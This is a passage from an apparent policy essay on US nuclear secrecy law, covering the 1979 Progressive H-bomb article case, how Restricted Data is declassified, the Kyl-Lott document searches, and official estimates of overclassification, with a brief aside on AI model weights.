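The magazine soon had better evidence that the information was public. Dmitri Rotow, whose research in the Los Alamos library had already embarrassed the Energy Department, found a revealing 1956 weapons report there that officials had declassified by mistake. Warren's *Memorandum and Order* records that he heard the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a closed hearing on June 12. He refused because he held that an official error did not put the report in the public domain.

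The federal appeals court in Chicago refused to speed up the case, and in July the Supreme Court declined to order it to, with two justices dissenting. The majority held that the magazine had forfeited any right to a faster hearing through its own delays. At the appeal in September, the government added the novel argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical information.

While the case was still in court, Charles Hansen, a hobbyist and computer programmer in California, was running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first design that the Energy Department classified would win. On August 27 he sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing his own account of hydrogen bomb design. Hansen had not seen Morland's article, but according to the House Committee on Government Operations his letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted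 Data.

The department tried to reach every recipient. On September 15 the government obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin paper, printed the letter. Officials had not known it had a copy. On September 17 the government announced that it was dropping both cases as moot, because publication had left nothing for a court to prevent. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1 without an opinion on the merits. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

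An injunction binds the people it names and those working with them. That may be enough to prevent publication when one newspaper has the only copy of a stolen document, but Hansen had produced his version independently, and the *Press Connection* was not under any order. The government could have kept suing, but it would have needed to learn of each new version before publication. Energy Department witnesses told the House committee that requiring private researchers to submit their work for review was a "particularly complex" problem, and the committee concluded that the law did not require researchers to do so.

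### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

The Energy Department's security rules barred its weapons experts from publicly confirming or denying that an article on weapon design was accurate. The lawsuit made silence difficult because the government, to show that publication would cause grave harm, had to persuade a judge that Morland had got important things right.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore in a public affidavit that the article described the basic principles correctly "in general". Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant to the department, swore that the article went further than any other publication in identifying the type of design in the American stockpile. Morland could not have established either point himself. DeVolpi and colleagues argued that without official verification his article would have had essentially no value to another country.

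Their argument may go too far, because a capable laboratory could test some of Morland's ideas against known physics. But confirmation is clearly valuable in itself. Warren found that public sources suggested "a number of possible designs" and that none correctly described the American type. If there were ten such designs, all equally plausible, a foreign laboratory that learned which one was correct could drop the other nine and avoid the blind alleys that worried Warren. Even Warren's published findings gave readers some of this help.

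The officials' confirmation did little harm while the article stayed secret, because few people knew exactly what they were confirming. It became useful to outsiders once the article came out. So by suing, the government risked making the information more valuable if it failed to suppress the article.

The four physicists complained about the affidavits in a letter to Senator John Glenn in April 1979. His committee passed the letter to the Energy Department, which classified it. The *Daily Californian* published it anyway, and the department declassified it in March 1980, one day before a congressional hearing on the case. The House committee agreed with the physicists that releasing the affidavits was a serious breach of security, but the department maintained that Rosengren's affidavit was unclassified.

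The government could have avoided some of the damage by filing these two affidavits under seal, as it did with many others. Even so, when the government sues over a named article, it reveals to everyone that officials consider something in it important.

### What the case settled

The case showed that a federal trial judge would enforce the born-secret provisions against a magazine. Warren ruled that "communicates" in the Act includes publishing, that its relevant provisions were neither vague nor too broad as applied, and that the injunction did not violate the First Amendment. He also wrote that he could have issued the injunction without any statute because the likely harm was so grave.

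Judge Warren did not expressly discuss the born-secret doctrine. His order assumed that a private citizen's own work could be Restricted Data, but he did not examine the doubts government lawyers had in the 1960s about the Act's wording and history. No higher court ruled on whether the Act covers such work or whether the doctrine is constitutional, and the injunction was only preliminary. The House Committee on Government Operations called the decision's value as a precedent unclear. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes more confidently that it "continues to provide precedent" for later classification decisions. Other judges may find Warren's reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's decision does not bind them. The case is therefore a weak legal basis for restricting anything else, including AI model weights.

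Both sides could claim some success. The Energy Department told Congress that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism", since the government had won court orders in both cases. Representative McCloskey, who wanted to narrow the Act, replied that the law had not suppressed the information. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that Hansen's letter had given the government a way out that left its interpretation of the Act intact. This seems right, because an appeals court might have struck down the doctrine, and dismissal spared the government that risk.

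### Why prosecutions are rare

The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry after the two cases collapsed. The *Chicago Tribune*, which had printed Hansen's letter while it was still classified, was among the possible defendants. On September 4, 1980, the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. Before 1979, the only reported cases under the Act's main ban on communicating Restricted Data had involved espionage. Convictions since then do not show that the law works against publishers. For example, Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data after he tried to sell submarine reactor secrets to a foreign country.

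One obstacle is that the state of mind the Act requires is hard to prove against someone who publishes openly for a political purpose. Hansen, for instance, wrote his letter partly to complain that the government had not prosecuted prominent people who he believed had revealed secrets themselves.

A trial could also reveal more than the original disclosure. Prosecutors would have to show that the data fell within the Act and that the defendant had reason to expect harm. The defence would answer with its own experts and public sources, and outsiders could learn from the dispute which details mattered. The Justice Department feared as early as 1954 that a trial might put secret classification guides into evidence. The *Progressive* affidavits showed that officials could give away important information even in a civil case with sealed filings and closed hearings. In October 1980 Congress passed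 the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges decide before a criminal trial which secrets the parties may use and approve summaries as substitutes. This reduces the risk, but prosecutors still have to present enough evidence to convict.

Declassifying the material before a trial would make the trial safer but the charge less convincing. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at Livermore, faced an internal investigation over information in an affidavit he had written for the *Progressive* case. The Energy Department then reportedly declassified it. The laboratory's security manager said some people thought this would make a prosecution harder to sustain, even though DeWitt's original disclosure would still have been illegal.

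The government also had reason to avoid a test case it might lose. In 1980 McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true". He denied that the department was delaying a decision in order to frighten scientists, but said the delay might have that effect.

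## How information leaves the Restricted Data category

The Energy Department reportedly declassified the information in Hugh DeWitt's affidavit. Information leaves the Restricted Data category only through an official decision like this. Neither a leak nor the passage of time removes it, although under the Code of Federal Regulations the department will consider declassifying information if its disclosure was authoritative or credible enough.

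### The procedure and its test

The current procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. (RD is Restricted Data, and the other initials stand for two categories that grew out of it.) It works roughly as follows:

1. Someone proposes a release. Anyone may do this, including members of the public, but the proposal must be in writing and describe the information. The department also looks for candidates itself when it reviews its classification guides.
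2. Officials check two lists of presumptions. They start by presuming that detailed weapon designs are restricted, even for retired weapons, and that basic science and civilian power reactors are open.
3. They weigh the same seven criteria that apply to new information. Besides the help to an adversary and the benefit to the public, these include the effect on foreign relations and whether publication would make a government programme cheaper to run.
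4. The head of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides, using the Act's "undue risk" test.
5. If the information is mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, the Defense Department must agree. If the two departments disagree, the President decides.

This releases the information, but documents containing it keep their markings until an authorised reviewer has checked them. In the 1990s the department normally required two reviews of each document, according to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*.

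The regulation sets no deadline for answering a proposal, and outsiders have to describe information they may never have seen. People who already have access to the information can formally challenge its classification. Their agency must respond within 60 days, and they can appeal if they have no answer after 180 days.

Officials may not keep information secret to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. The rule guards against cases like that of 1947 and 1948, when officials at the Atomic Energy Commission told their classification staff not to release documents about wartime radiation experiments on human beings. Quist records that the reasons they gave included public relations and possible lawsuits.

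### Formerly Restricted Data

Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, but it has been moved out of the Restricted Data category so that the armed forces can handle it under their own security rules.

Under the 1946 Act, nobody could see Restricted Data without a clearance from the Commission. The background checks were so slow that some servicemen reached the end of their enlistment before they were cleared, according to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. In 1954 Congress therefore let the Commission and the Defense Department jointly transfer information that "relates primarily to the military utilization of atomic weapons", provided they agreed that ordinary military security could protect it. Typical examples are the explosive power of particular weapons and the places where the military stored them. (A similar category covers intelligence about other countries'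 nuclear programmes, which the Energy Department transfers jointly with the Director of National Intelligence.)

The transfer makes the information easier for soldiers to use but does little for the public. Both departments must still agree before they can publish it, and its classification still has no expiry date. In 2015 the government still treated the fact that the United States had deployed nuclear weapons in Italy, Turkey, the Netherlands and Belgium as an official secret, according to *7,00 Warheads in NATO’s Forces* (2015) by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that seeks the release of government records.

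The case for keeping old deployments secret is mostly diplomatic. In a report to Congress, the Department of Energy (1999) argued that revealing them might break agreements and damage relations with other countries. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the ordinary classification system was built to handle reasons of that kind. An internal Energy Department study in 1992 and a departmental review completed in 1997 both recommended abolishing Formerly Restricted Data and moving its contents into the ordinary system, but the category still exists.

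### The Tolman Committee and the first releases

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb would work. General Groves told Congress in October 1945 that the world's scientists had learned more from the bombing than they could have from anything else.

Days later the government published the Smyth Report, physicist Henry Smyth's general account of the project. Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, had written rules for what it could contain. Information had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to be something competent scientists already knew or could work out. And it had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something 15 scientists in a good college laboratory could discover within a year. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, estimated that the report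 would save another country no more than three months.

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a lasting policy. Tolman's committee had seven members, all scientists who had worked on the bomb, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. They saw good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years. But they warned that such control would "weaken us disastrously" in perhaps twenty years, because American strength in the long run depended on open science. They sorted the project's subjects into three classes:

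- basic science with little direct bearing on weapons, for immediate release
- science and technology with both peaceful and military uses, for release depending on how likely war seemed
- information of immediate military use, to stay secret until the threat of atomic war receded

President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide followed on March 30, 1946. At first the Army refused to publish anything that the guide did not specifically list as open. The scientists who reviewed documents objected that the guide was supposed to leave details to their judgement, and the Army gave way. Reviewers had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents for the new Commission and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them.

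In 1948 the Commission sped up publication by listing fields of research that were unlikely to produce secrets and letting laboratory directors publish reports in those fields without sending them for review. By 1949 more than half of the technical papers from its laboratories came out this way.

### The opening to civilian industry

The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to release only data that could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". That was a hard test to pass, since almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The Commission's director of classification complained that it was difficult to reach such a conclusion about anything. The 1954 Act replaced this test with the "undue risk" test, which allows some risk.

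Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might be useful to industry. They declassified 10,916 and lowered another 8,574 to Confidential, which companies could see with an "L" clearance, which was easier to get. In 1957 a second group reviewed 18,677 documents, declassifying 9,076 and lowering the classification of another 5,297.

In the mid-1990s the Energy Department estimated how much it and its predecessors had released in each field:

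| Field | Share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | All | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | All | 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | About half | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About half | 1993 |

The last two rows are rough, because it is hard to say what counts as half of a field's information, but the gap between the fields is very large. Civilian reactor technology took 13 years from the first Act to leave the category completely, under pressure from companies and two United Nations conferences. Isotope separation also has a civilian use, since most power reactors need enriched uranium, but the same equipment can make material for bombs.

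### Inertial confinement fusion

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, is a research field close to weapons work. One laboratory method holds very hot gas inside a magnetic field. Another, inertial confinement, uses lasers or other beams to compress a tiny pellet of fuel so fast that it can burn before it flies apart. A hydrogen bomb also has to compress and heat fusion fuel, so some pellet research is relevant to weapon design.

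The Commission began secret work on controlled fusion in 1951 and acknowledged it in 1955. The United States and Britain then announced that they were declassifying all research on the subject. (Quist dates this to August 1957, but the Geneva conference where they announced it met in 1958.)

This did not keep later fusion research open. Officials treated Keith Brueckner's 1970 patent application on fuel pellets as Restricted Data until 1974, even though the invention came from a private company and the field was supposedly open. They also revised their guidance on laser fusion in 1974.

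In 1956 the Commission assured Congress that new findings in a released area were open from the start. Brueckner's experience suggests that this assurance was unreliable when somebody found a new approach. Under current federal regulations, the director of classification can decide that new information in a previously released area is Restricted Data, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature.

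Magnetic fusion technology is now on the list of subjects that officials presume to be open. Inertial fusion is on neither that list nor the list of subjects presumed to be restricted, so officials have to judge it topic by topic, almost seventy years after the Geneva announcement. They do presume that some data on how materials behave in the conditions of a nuclear explosion is restricted, if it is mainly useful for weapons.

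### A fast review that went wrong

In 1971, after the Pentagon Papers affair, the Commission set out to remove unnecessary secrecy from its files. By the end of 1978, reviewers had examined about 2.8 million documents and declassified 52 percent of them.

At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 documents per person per day. The programme required one review of each document instead of the usual two. Many reviewers were technical experts with no training in classification, and some released documents outside their own subjects.

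The weapon design report that Dmitri Rotow found in the Los Alamos library in 1978 had been declassified by mistake. Congress's auditors later reported that 6 percent of the documents declassified there in 1973 should have stayed secret. That figure came from boxes that had already worried a historian, so it may be too high for the whole programme. The Energy Department put the overall error rate between 1 and 3 percent, or roughly 15,000 to 44,000 documents.

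In response, the department decided in 1979 to review every document from the programme again and, in the meantime, to protect them all as if they had never been declassified. It estimated that at least 97 percent of the releases had been correct, but it could not tell which ones without checking each document.

### The openness initiative of the 1990s

Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first Energy Secretary, tried again after the Cold War. On December 7, 1993, she announced what she called the largest declassification in the department's history, followed by further releases in 1994, 1996 and 1997. The department had 2 large document reviews under way in 1994 and 20 by February 1997, and each document now received two reviews. The department also began to publish a list of its declassification decisions since 1946, which ran to more than 150 pages by 2001. Such a list would have helped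 the scientists and editors of the 1950s who could not find out what was open, but later editions are for official use only.

Quist accepts that O'Leary's release may have been the largest by volume, but considers the Smyth Report more significant because of its value to countries that wanted a bomb. The number of pages or decisions is a poor measure of how much a release matters.

O'Leary also ordered a review of the rules themselves. Starting in 1995, about 50 specialists examined thousands of topics in some 50 headquarters guides and 800 local ones. Their January 1997 final report led to the declassification of many topics. It also recommended that Congress abolish the born-secret rule and let the Energy Secretary designate which information was Restricted Data, but the group wanted stricter protection for 137 topics. Quist doubted the process because each working group met for only four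 to six days and mostly revised drafts from the department's own declassification office.

Congress kept the rule. The 1992 internal study had also proposed removing privately generated information from the category, and that did not happen either. But the current regulation makes such information harder to classify. Only the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify it, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice of the decision.

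Much of the progress depended on O'Leary personally. In *Government still too good at keeping secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, described her as an exception among senior officials, few of whom see secrecy reform as in their own interest. He added that Congress was making a special effort to resist the administration's changes.

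### The Kyl and Lott amendments

Clinton's 1995 order on ordinary secrets set a deadline for releasing most historical records more than 25 years old. To meet it, agencies checked samples of their files before releasing whole series. They missed nuclear documents among the other papers, including some that were clearly marked.

In July 1998 three senators, including Jon Kyl, complained that officials were releasing nuclear secrets in a "frenzied attempt" to meet the deadline. The Kyl amendment, which became law that October, requires agencies to check historical records page by page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data before declassifying them, unless the records are "highly unlikely" to contain any. If they find some, the Energy Secretary must approve the release. The Lott amendment followed in 1999, and Energy Department reviewers went back through files already open to the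 public at the National Archives. The page-by-page rule is still in force, and Congress restated it in December 2025 in the U.S. Code's *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*.

The Department of Energy (1999) and its later reports, including the Department of Energy's third report and the Department of Energy's twenty-fifth, told Congress what the searches had found:

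| Report | Pages examined | Nuclear information found |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 948,000 | Documents with about 14,890 pages |
| December 1999 | About 52 million | 25 documents |
| May 2001 | About 100 million | 840 pages in 288 documents |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 pages in 515 documents |

The figure of 14,890 probably counts every page of the affected documents, because later running totals of the restricted pages alone are smaller.

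By August 2006, reviewers had examined 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, according to *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006). They had withdrawn 6,640 pages, according to a National Security Archive announcement reposted as Infowarrior's *More on....Cold War Blackout*. That is about one page in 31,000, at a cost of around $3,300 per withdrawn page.

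Most of the withdrawn pages held Formerly Restricted Data. Aftergood (2006) noted in *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* that the most common find was the location of old weapons depots. Only 339 of the 1,193 pages covered by the May 2007 report contained Restricted Data, the category that includes weapon design. If the share was similar in earlier years, each of those pages cost nearly $12,000 to find.

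The results varied widely between batches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) reported that one search in 2006 found nine pages in 2.5 million, but a report a few months later listed 736 pages in 465,000. The department's November report listed only 38 pages, and the Federation's *Some 2006 Leftovers* suggested that the search had reached diminishing returns. The 1,193 pages came the following spring, so a few low counts evidently did not reliably indicate what the remaining files contained.

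The search was worth $22 million if it kept even one useful weapon design from a hostile government. But the Department of Energy reported in 1999 that it had compelling evidence of only one case in which someone had obtained and used the released information. In that case, a researcher had used information about weapons deployed in a foreign country in the early 1950s, though a spy would have been less likely to leave evidence. William Burr of the National Security Archive thought it understandable to look for design information, but argued that better guidelines would have stopped the department from also impounding documents with little or no sensitivity.

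### Why release is slow

Several agencies may have to consent to a release, and any of them can delay it by doing nothing. The President can settle a disagreement between the Energy and Defense Departments, but only if it is important enough to reach the White House. Other agencies' records can also require outside consent. For example, the State Department cannot declassify one of its files alone if the file contains a paragraph of Restricted Data.

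Expert reviewers are also scarce, and the work is hard to divide among them. Quist points out that authors often put nuclear secrets into documents that don't need them. A report on reactors might mention a detail of weapon design, and a reviewer who knows only reactors could miss it. Some technical remarks only imply a secret, so the reviewer must know enough to recognize the implication.

Nuclear secrets have no expiry date, so a backlog does not shrink by itself. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026), a measure meant to cut regulation, would have made the department's nuclear classification regulation, including its declassification rules, lapse after five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew the measure in July after objections, but a parallel proposal remains open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based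 Regulating* (2026). If the regulation lapsed, Restricted Data would stay secret under the Act, but the detailed procedure for releasing it would disappear.

The strongest defence of slow release is that an old bomb design may be more useful to a new nuclear power than a modern one, whereas most military secrets lose value as equipment goes out of service. The Department of Energy argued that older weapons are often technically simpler, so a country with enough information and material could build one more easily and with a better chance of success. Official documents also confirm which approaches worked, as the affidavits in the *Progressive* case did.

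Mistakes are also hard to reverse. The department can withdraw a document released in error, but it cannot retrieve the copies. The 1992 and 1997 reviews both called for Congress to allow reclassification of information after a proper release, which suggests that officials did not think they already had that power.

This defence is much weaker for old storage sites, which made up much of what the searches found. A National Academy of Sciences committee proposed in 1995 that the department keep strict security around a few narrowly defined areas and reduce or end secrecy around less sensitive ones. It also wanted whoever argued for secrecy to bear the burden of proof. Quist replied that this seemed inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, because Congress had already made the information secret and left officials only the power to release it.

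## How much is overclassified, and why

The ordinary classification system already puts the burden of proof on the official who wants secrecy, as the National Academy of Sciences committee wanted for nuclear information. Yet official inquiries since the 1950s have found that agencies classify too much. The inquiries mostly agree on why, but estimates of how much classification is needless range from about 1.5 percent to 99 percent.

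### Inquiries before 1997

In August 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson appointed a committee to find out how to stop leaks. Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, chaired it, and the other members were a retired admiral and three retired generals. After speaking to about fifty people, the Coolidge Committee (1956) concluded that the department withheld too much information and also let too much leak. It thought overclassification made the leaks worse, because the amount of classified paper had made people casual about the secrets that mattered.

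The committee considered the rules sound and blamed the way people applied them. Hundreds of thousands of people had to work with vague definitions of damage, and two reasonable men with the same knowledge could disagree about a document. Some officials tried to protect things that nobody could hide, such as the shape of a test aircraft that its manufacturer had to roll out beside a public highway. But the committee found no case of officials using secrecy to cover up mistakes, and it thought the public rarely needed the information that overclassification withheld. (A committee that mostly talked to officials might well have missed a cover-up.)

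Congress had set up its own inquiry in 1955, the Wright Commission, chaired by the lawyer Loyd Wright. It worked for 18 months without a public hearing. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, it warned in 1957 that overclassification endangered national security, and it proposed abolishing the Confidential level. But it also wanted to criminalize the disclosure of classified information by journalists. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in his *Chairman's Foreword* to his commission's 1997 report that nobody seriously considered the Wright Commission's proposals.

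The next major study came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department. In 1970 its Task Force on Secrecy, under the physicist Frederick Seitz, concluded that the department could profitably cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. This was a judgement about good policy rather than a count of mistakes. Part of the cut would have come from ending secrecy sooner, normally after five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, the task force's members thought the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness in all areas, but agreed that this was not practical at the time.

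William Florence, a retired Air Force classification official, estimated in the early 1970s that the Defense Department had at least 20 million classified documents and that 99 percent of them did not qualify for classification under a strict reading of the rules. Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013) reproduces his estimate from a 1976 CIA study. Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* reports that the Army had classified a modern version of the bow and arrow, and that the Navy had classified a report about shark attacks from 1916.

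In 1985 a Defense Department commission led by Richard Stilwell, a retired general, agreed that "too much information appears to be classified". But the commission found no verifiable figures on how much classified material the department and its contractors produced, Relyea (1998) told Congress in *Managing Secrecy*. In 1994 another official panel, the Joint Security Commission, wrote in *Classification Management* that the classification system had "grown out of control".

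### The Moynihan Commission

Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy in April 1994. It asked the commission to recommend ways to classify less and so protect the remaining secrets better. It also asked the commission to look at how the government grants security clearances.

All 12 members approved the 16 recommendations in the final report of March 1997. Their agreement is notable because President Clinton and the leaders of both parties in Congress had chosen them, and several had spent years working with secrets. Moynihan, the chairman, was a Democrat from New York, and Larry Combest, the vice chairman, was a Texas Republican who chaired the House intelligence committee. John Deutch was running the CIA when Clinton appointed him, and Martin Faga had run the agency responsible for spy satellites. Jesse Helms, one of the Senate's best-known conservatives,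 was also a member.

The Moynihan Commission heard witnesses, met with defence contractors and interviewed officials. It also held a public roundtable at the National Archives, where the listed panelists included Alexander DeVolpi, one of the physicists who had supported *The Progressive* in 1979. Its staff surveyed federal agencies about their secrecy markings and read roughly 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

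The Moynihan Commission did not try to measure what share of classified information is overclassified. It also left out the effect of security rules on the private sector, including invention secrecy orders and export controls, except where they directly concerned government secrets. Its findings are therefore of little use for predicting how a secrecy rule would work for information that companies produce on their own.

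The Moynihan Commission's main conclusion was that the system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". *Rethinking Classification*, its chapter on how officials make secrets, described staff who classified "more by rote than by reason". One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives because the person who signed it was under cover. The agency could have left the name out. Another had classified the whole agenda of a meeting with the commission because of one word. When the commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

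The government had already tried to limit how many people could create secrets. The number of officials with original classification authority fell from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995. But about two million officials and one million contractor employees could still classify derivatively, and the commission found that most of them had little or no formal training in it. Many didn't realise they were classifying information.

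### Secrecy as regulation

Moynihan wanted the public to think of secrecy as a form of government regulation, one that governs what people may know rather than how they behave. The government has published ordinary regulations in the *Federal Register* since the 1930s, and a 1946 law lets citizens challenge them in court. Moynihan called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation because people cannot see which information the government has withheld.

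Excessive secrecy lasts partly because people rarely complain about restrictions they cannot see. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described declassification as a kind of deregulation. At the time, the government was keeping secret more than 1.5 billion pages of records that were over 25 years old.

Combest agreed that secrecy was a form of regulation but pointed out that some regulation is necessary. He was right that the comparison doesn't show how much secrecy is too much. It only suggests that the usual pressures against excess will be weak.

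Moynihan said less about the born-secret rule, but he cited the Energy Department's born-classified information as the opposite of the culture he hoped for, in which secrecy was "not the starting place". The commission reported that the Atomic Energy Act governed between 80 and 90 percent of that department's classification decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office, whose reviews provide much of the best evidence on overclassification, had no authority over those decisions. Nuclear secrets could therefore look less overclassified simply because no independent body had checked them.

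### The estimates side by side

A later estimate came from Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey who led the 9/11 Commission. In July 2004 he said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. In testimony to a House committee, the director of the National Security Archive cited this as the best-informed view of recent secrets (Blanton 2016).

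Blanton also used the record of an interagency panel that President Clinton's 1995 order had created. Members of the public can appeal to the panel when an agency refuses to declassify a document, and it had overruled the agencies more than 70 percent of the time.

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to review their agencies' classification practices by September 2013 and again by September 2016. For the first review, the Justice Department's inspector general examined a small sample of documents and found some needless markings and much confusion about the rules, but no sign of widespread misclassification.

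The table sets out the main estimates. The Moynihan Commission had collected several of the earlier ones.

| Who made the estimate | Share judged needless | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seitz task force, 1970 | Perhaps 90% of scientific and technical secrets | Expert panel's judgement |
| William Florence, early 1970s | 99% of Defense Department documents | Former official's impression |
| Oversight office, 1982 | About 5% | Document reviews |
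| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | Roughly 90% | What would lose protection under the staff's proposed new rules |
| Rodney McDaniel, former National Security Council official, 1991 | 90% | Former official's impression |
| Oversight office, 1992 | 1.5%, plus 1.7% "questionable" | Review of nearly 11,000 documents |
| Defense Department inspector general, 1995 | No figure, but not "too much" | Internal study |
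| Oversight office's director, 1996 | 5 to 10% "at most" | Official's judgement |
| Thomas Kean, 2004 | 75% | Impression from reading about the 9/11 attacks |
| Interagency appeals panel, by 2016 | More than 70% of decisions overruled | Appeals |
| Justice Department inspector general, 2013 | No figure, but not widespread | Small document sample |

The low estimates mostly come from inspectors and the high ones from outside experts and former officials, and the two groups were probably answering different questions. Inspectors check whether a marking follows the rules, while critics ask whether the information should be secret. If a classification guide unwisely lists the location of a long-closed base as Secret, an inspector would count every document that repeats the location as correctly marked, and a critic would count them all as mistakes. In principle, the oversight office's 1.5 percent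 and McDaniel's 90 percent could both be right.

None of these figures is reliable enough to use as a government-wide rate. The 1992 review is the most systematic, and it found only about 165 documents that clearly did not belong in the system. But an inspector who relies on the agency's own guide will miss mistakes in the guide. The high estimates have no sample that anyone else could check. The appeals figure is based on actual decisions, but people appeal when they care about a document and think they might win, so the documents the panel reviews are not representative. Most are also older, and a successful appeal may release only part of a document.

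Blanton said the commission gave McDaniel's estimate far more credence than the oversight office's, but the relevant chapter of its report does not show this. The commission listed the competing figures and concluded that attempts to find a precise number "may be futile" and that a number would not help much in finding causes or remedies. That seems too pessimistic about the value of measurement, because without a reliable rate nobody can tell whether a reform has worked.

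Some of the best evidence comes from inconsistent decisions about the same document. Blanton described a White House email to Colin Powell, then deputy national security adviser, that the same experienced reviewer handled twice in little more than a week. The first time, the reviewer blacked out the middle as Secret and released the top and bottom. The second time, he did the reverse. He later explained that different subjects had been in the news. In another case, the Pentagon's Joint Staff censored a 1986 document in November 2016, although another Pentagon office had released the whole text in 2010. Such cases show that officials applying the damage test can reach opposite conclusions about the same words, though they don't show how much is overclassified.

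### Why the government stopped counting

According to the oversight office, 94 percent of classification decisions between 1990 and 1995 were derivative, or about 16 for every original decision. By 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, the ratio had risen to about 838 to one.

That number is more precise than the data behind it. The Moynihan Commission explained that agencies had long estimated their totals from samples taken at different times and over different periods. Several agencies admitted that they did little to check the results. One "action" could be a one-page memo or a report of several hundred pages. Computers made the problem worse. If an analyst forwards a secret email to ten colleagues and six of them reply, an agency might count one decision or seven. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the data had become effectively useless by the time the office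 stopped publishing the totals.

Even if the agencies had overstated derivative decisions by a factor of two, there would still have been more than 400 for each original decision. Derivative classifiers were also drawing on decades of earlier decisions, so we can't infer that each original decision in 2017 led to hundreds of copies. But with so many derivative decisions, cutting the number of original classifiers can have only a limited effect on its own. Guides matter more. The Defense Department alone had over 2,000 in the 1990s, and the commission found that guides sometimes contradicted each other.

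The growth in the totals is much harder to interpret. Agencies reported about 3.6 million classification decisions in 1995. Center for American Progress' *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy* gives over 14 million for one year after the 2001 attacks, up 25 percent from the year before. Some of the increase since 1995 surely reflects more secrecy, but email and databases also produce many more copies of the same secret.

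Moynihan made the mistake of treating every designation as a new secret, or at least encouraged his readers to. He noted that agencies had made 21,871 original and 374,244 derivative Top Secret designations in 1995, and asked whether there could really be some 400,000 new secrets whose release would cause "exceptionally grave damage". There could have been fewer, since 17 documents that repeat one fact about a spy satellite contain only one secret. His doubts are more convincing when applied to the 21,871 original designations, which still amount to about 60 a day.

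### Why officials classify too much

The simplest explanation is that officials get into trouble for disclosing secrets but not for creating needless ones. The Coolidge Committee noticed in 1956 that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely did so for overprotecting information. In 1958 a House subcommittee under John Moss blamed much of the Defense Department's overclassification on the same imbalance. The Moynihan Commission found that incentives still favoured secrecy almost forty years later.

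The inequality in the first section shows how strong this effect can be. An official who thinks only about their career will judge each mistake by its personal consequences. If needless secrecy carries no penalty, *C* is zero and classifying is the safer choice whenever there is any chance of harm, so even an entirely honest official can classify almost everything.

Most classifiers are also copying an earlier marking, and in the 1990s most of them did not have to put their names on the result. People have little reason to question a marking that nobody can trace to them. Even original classifiers, who were supposed to ask whether information fell into an eligible category and then whether its release would cause damage, often skipped the second question and classified everything in the category. President Reagan's order had required roughly that for more than a decade.

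Some reasons for overclassifying had nothing to do with security. According to the 1976 CIA study that Unredacted quotes, some of the agency's offices published reports at the highest classification level because this gave them "greater status". One office routinely added codeword material, which needs special handling, so that a fast in-house press would print its reports the same day. Moynihan thought agencies also traded secrets, giving them up only in return for other secrets or for access.

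Officials sometimes classified information because no other marking seemed likely to protect it. The Coolidge Committee found that staff used secrecy stamps to protect personnel matters and frank advice to superiors. In the 1990s the Moynihan Commission counted at least 52 different markings for sensitive but unclassified information. Agencies did not trust one another to respect these markings, and some officials admitted that they improperly classified documents so that other agencies would protect them. Ending overclassification may therefore require a reliable way to protect sensitive information that does not need to be classified.

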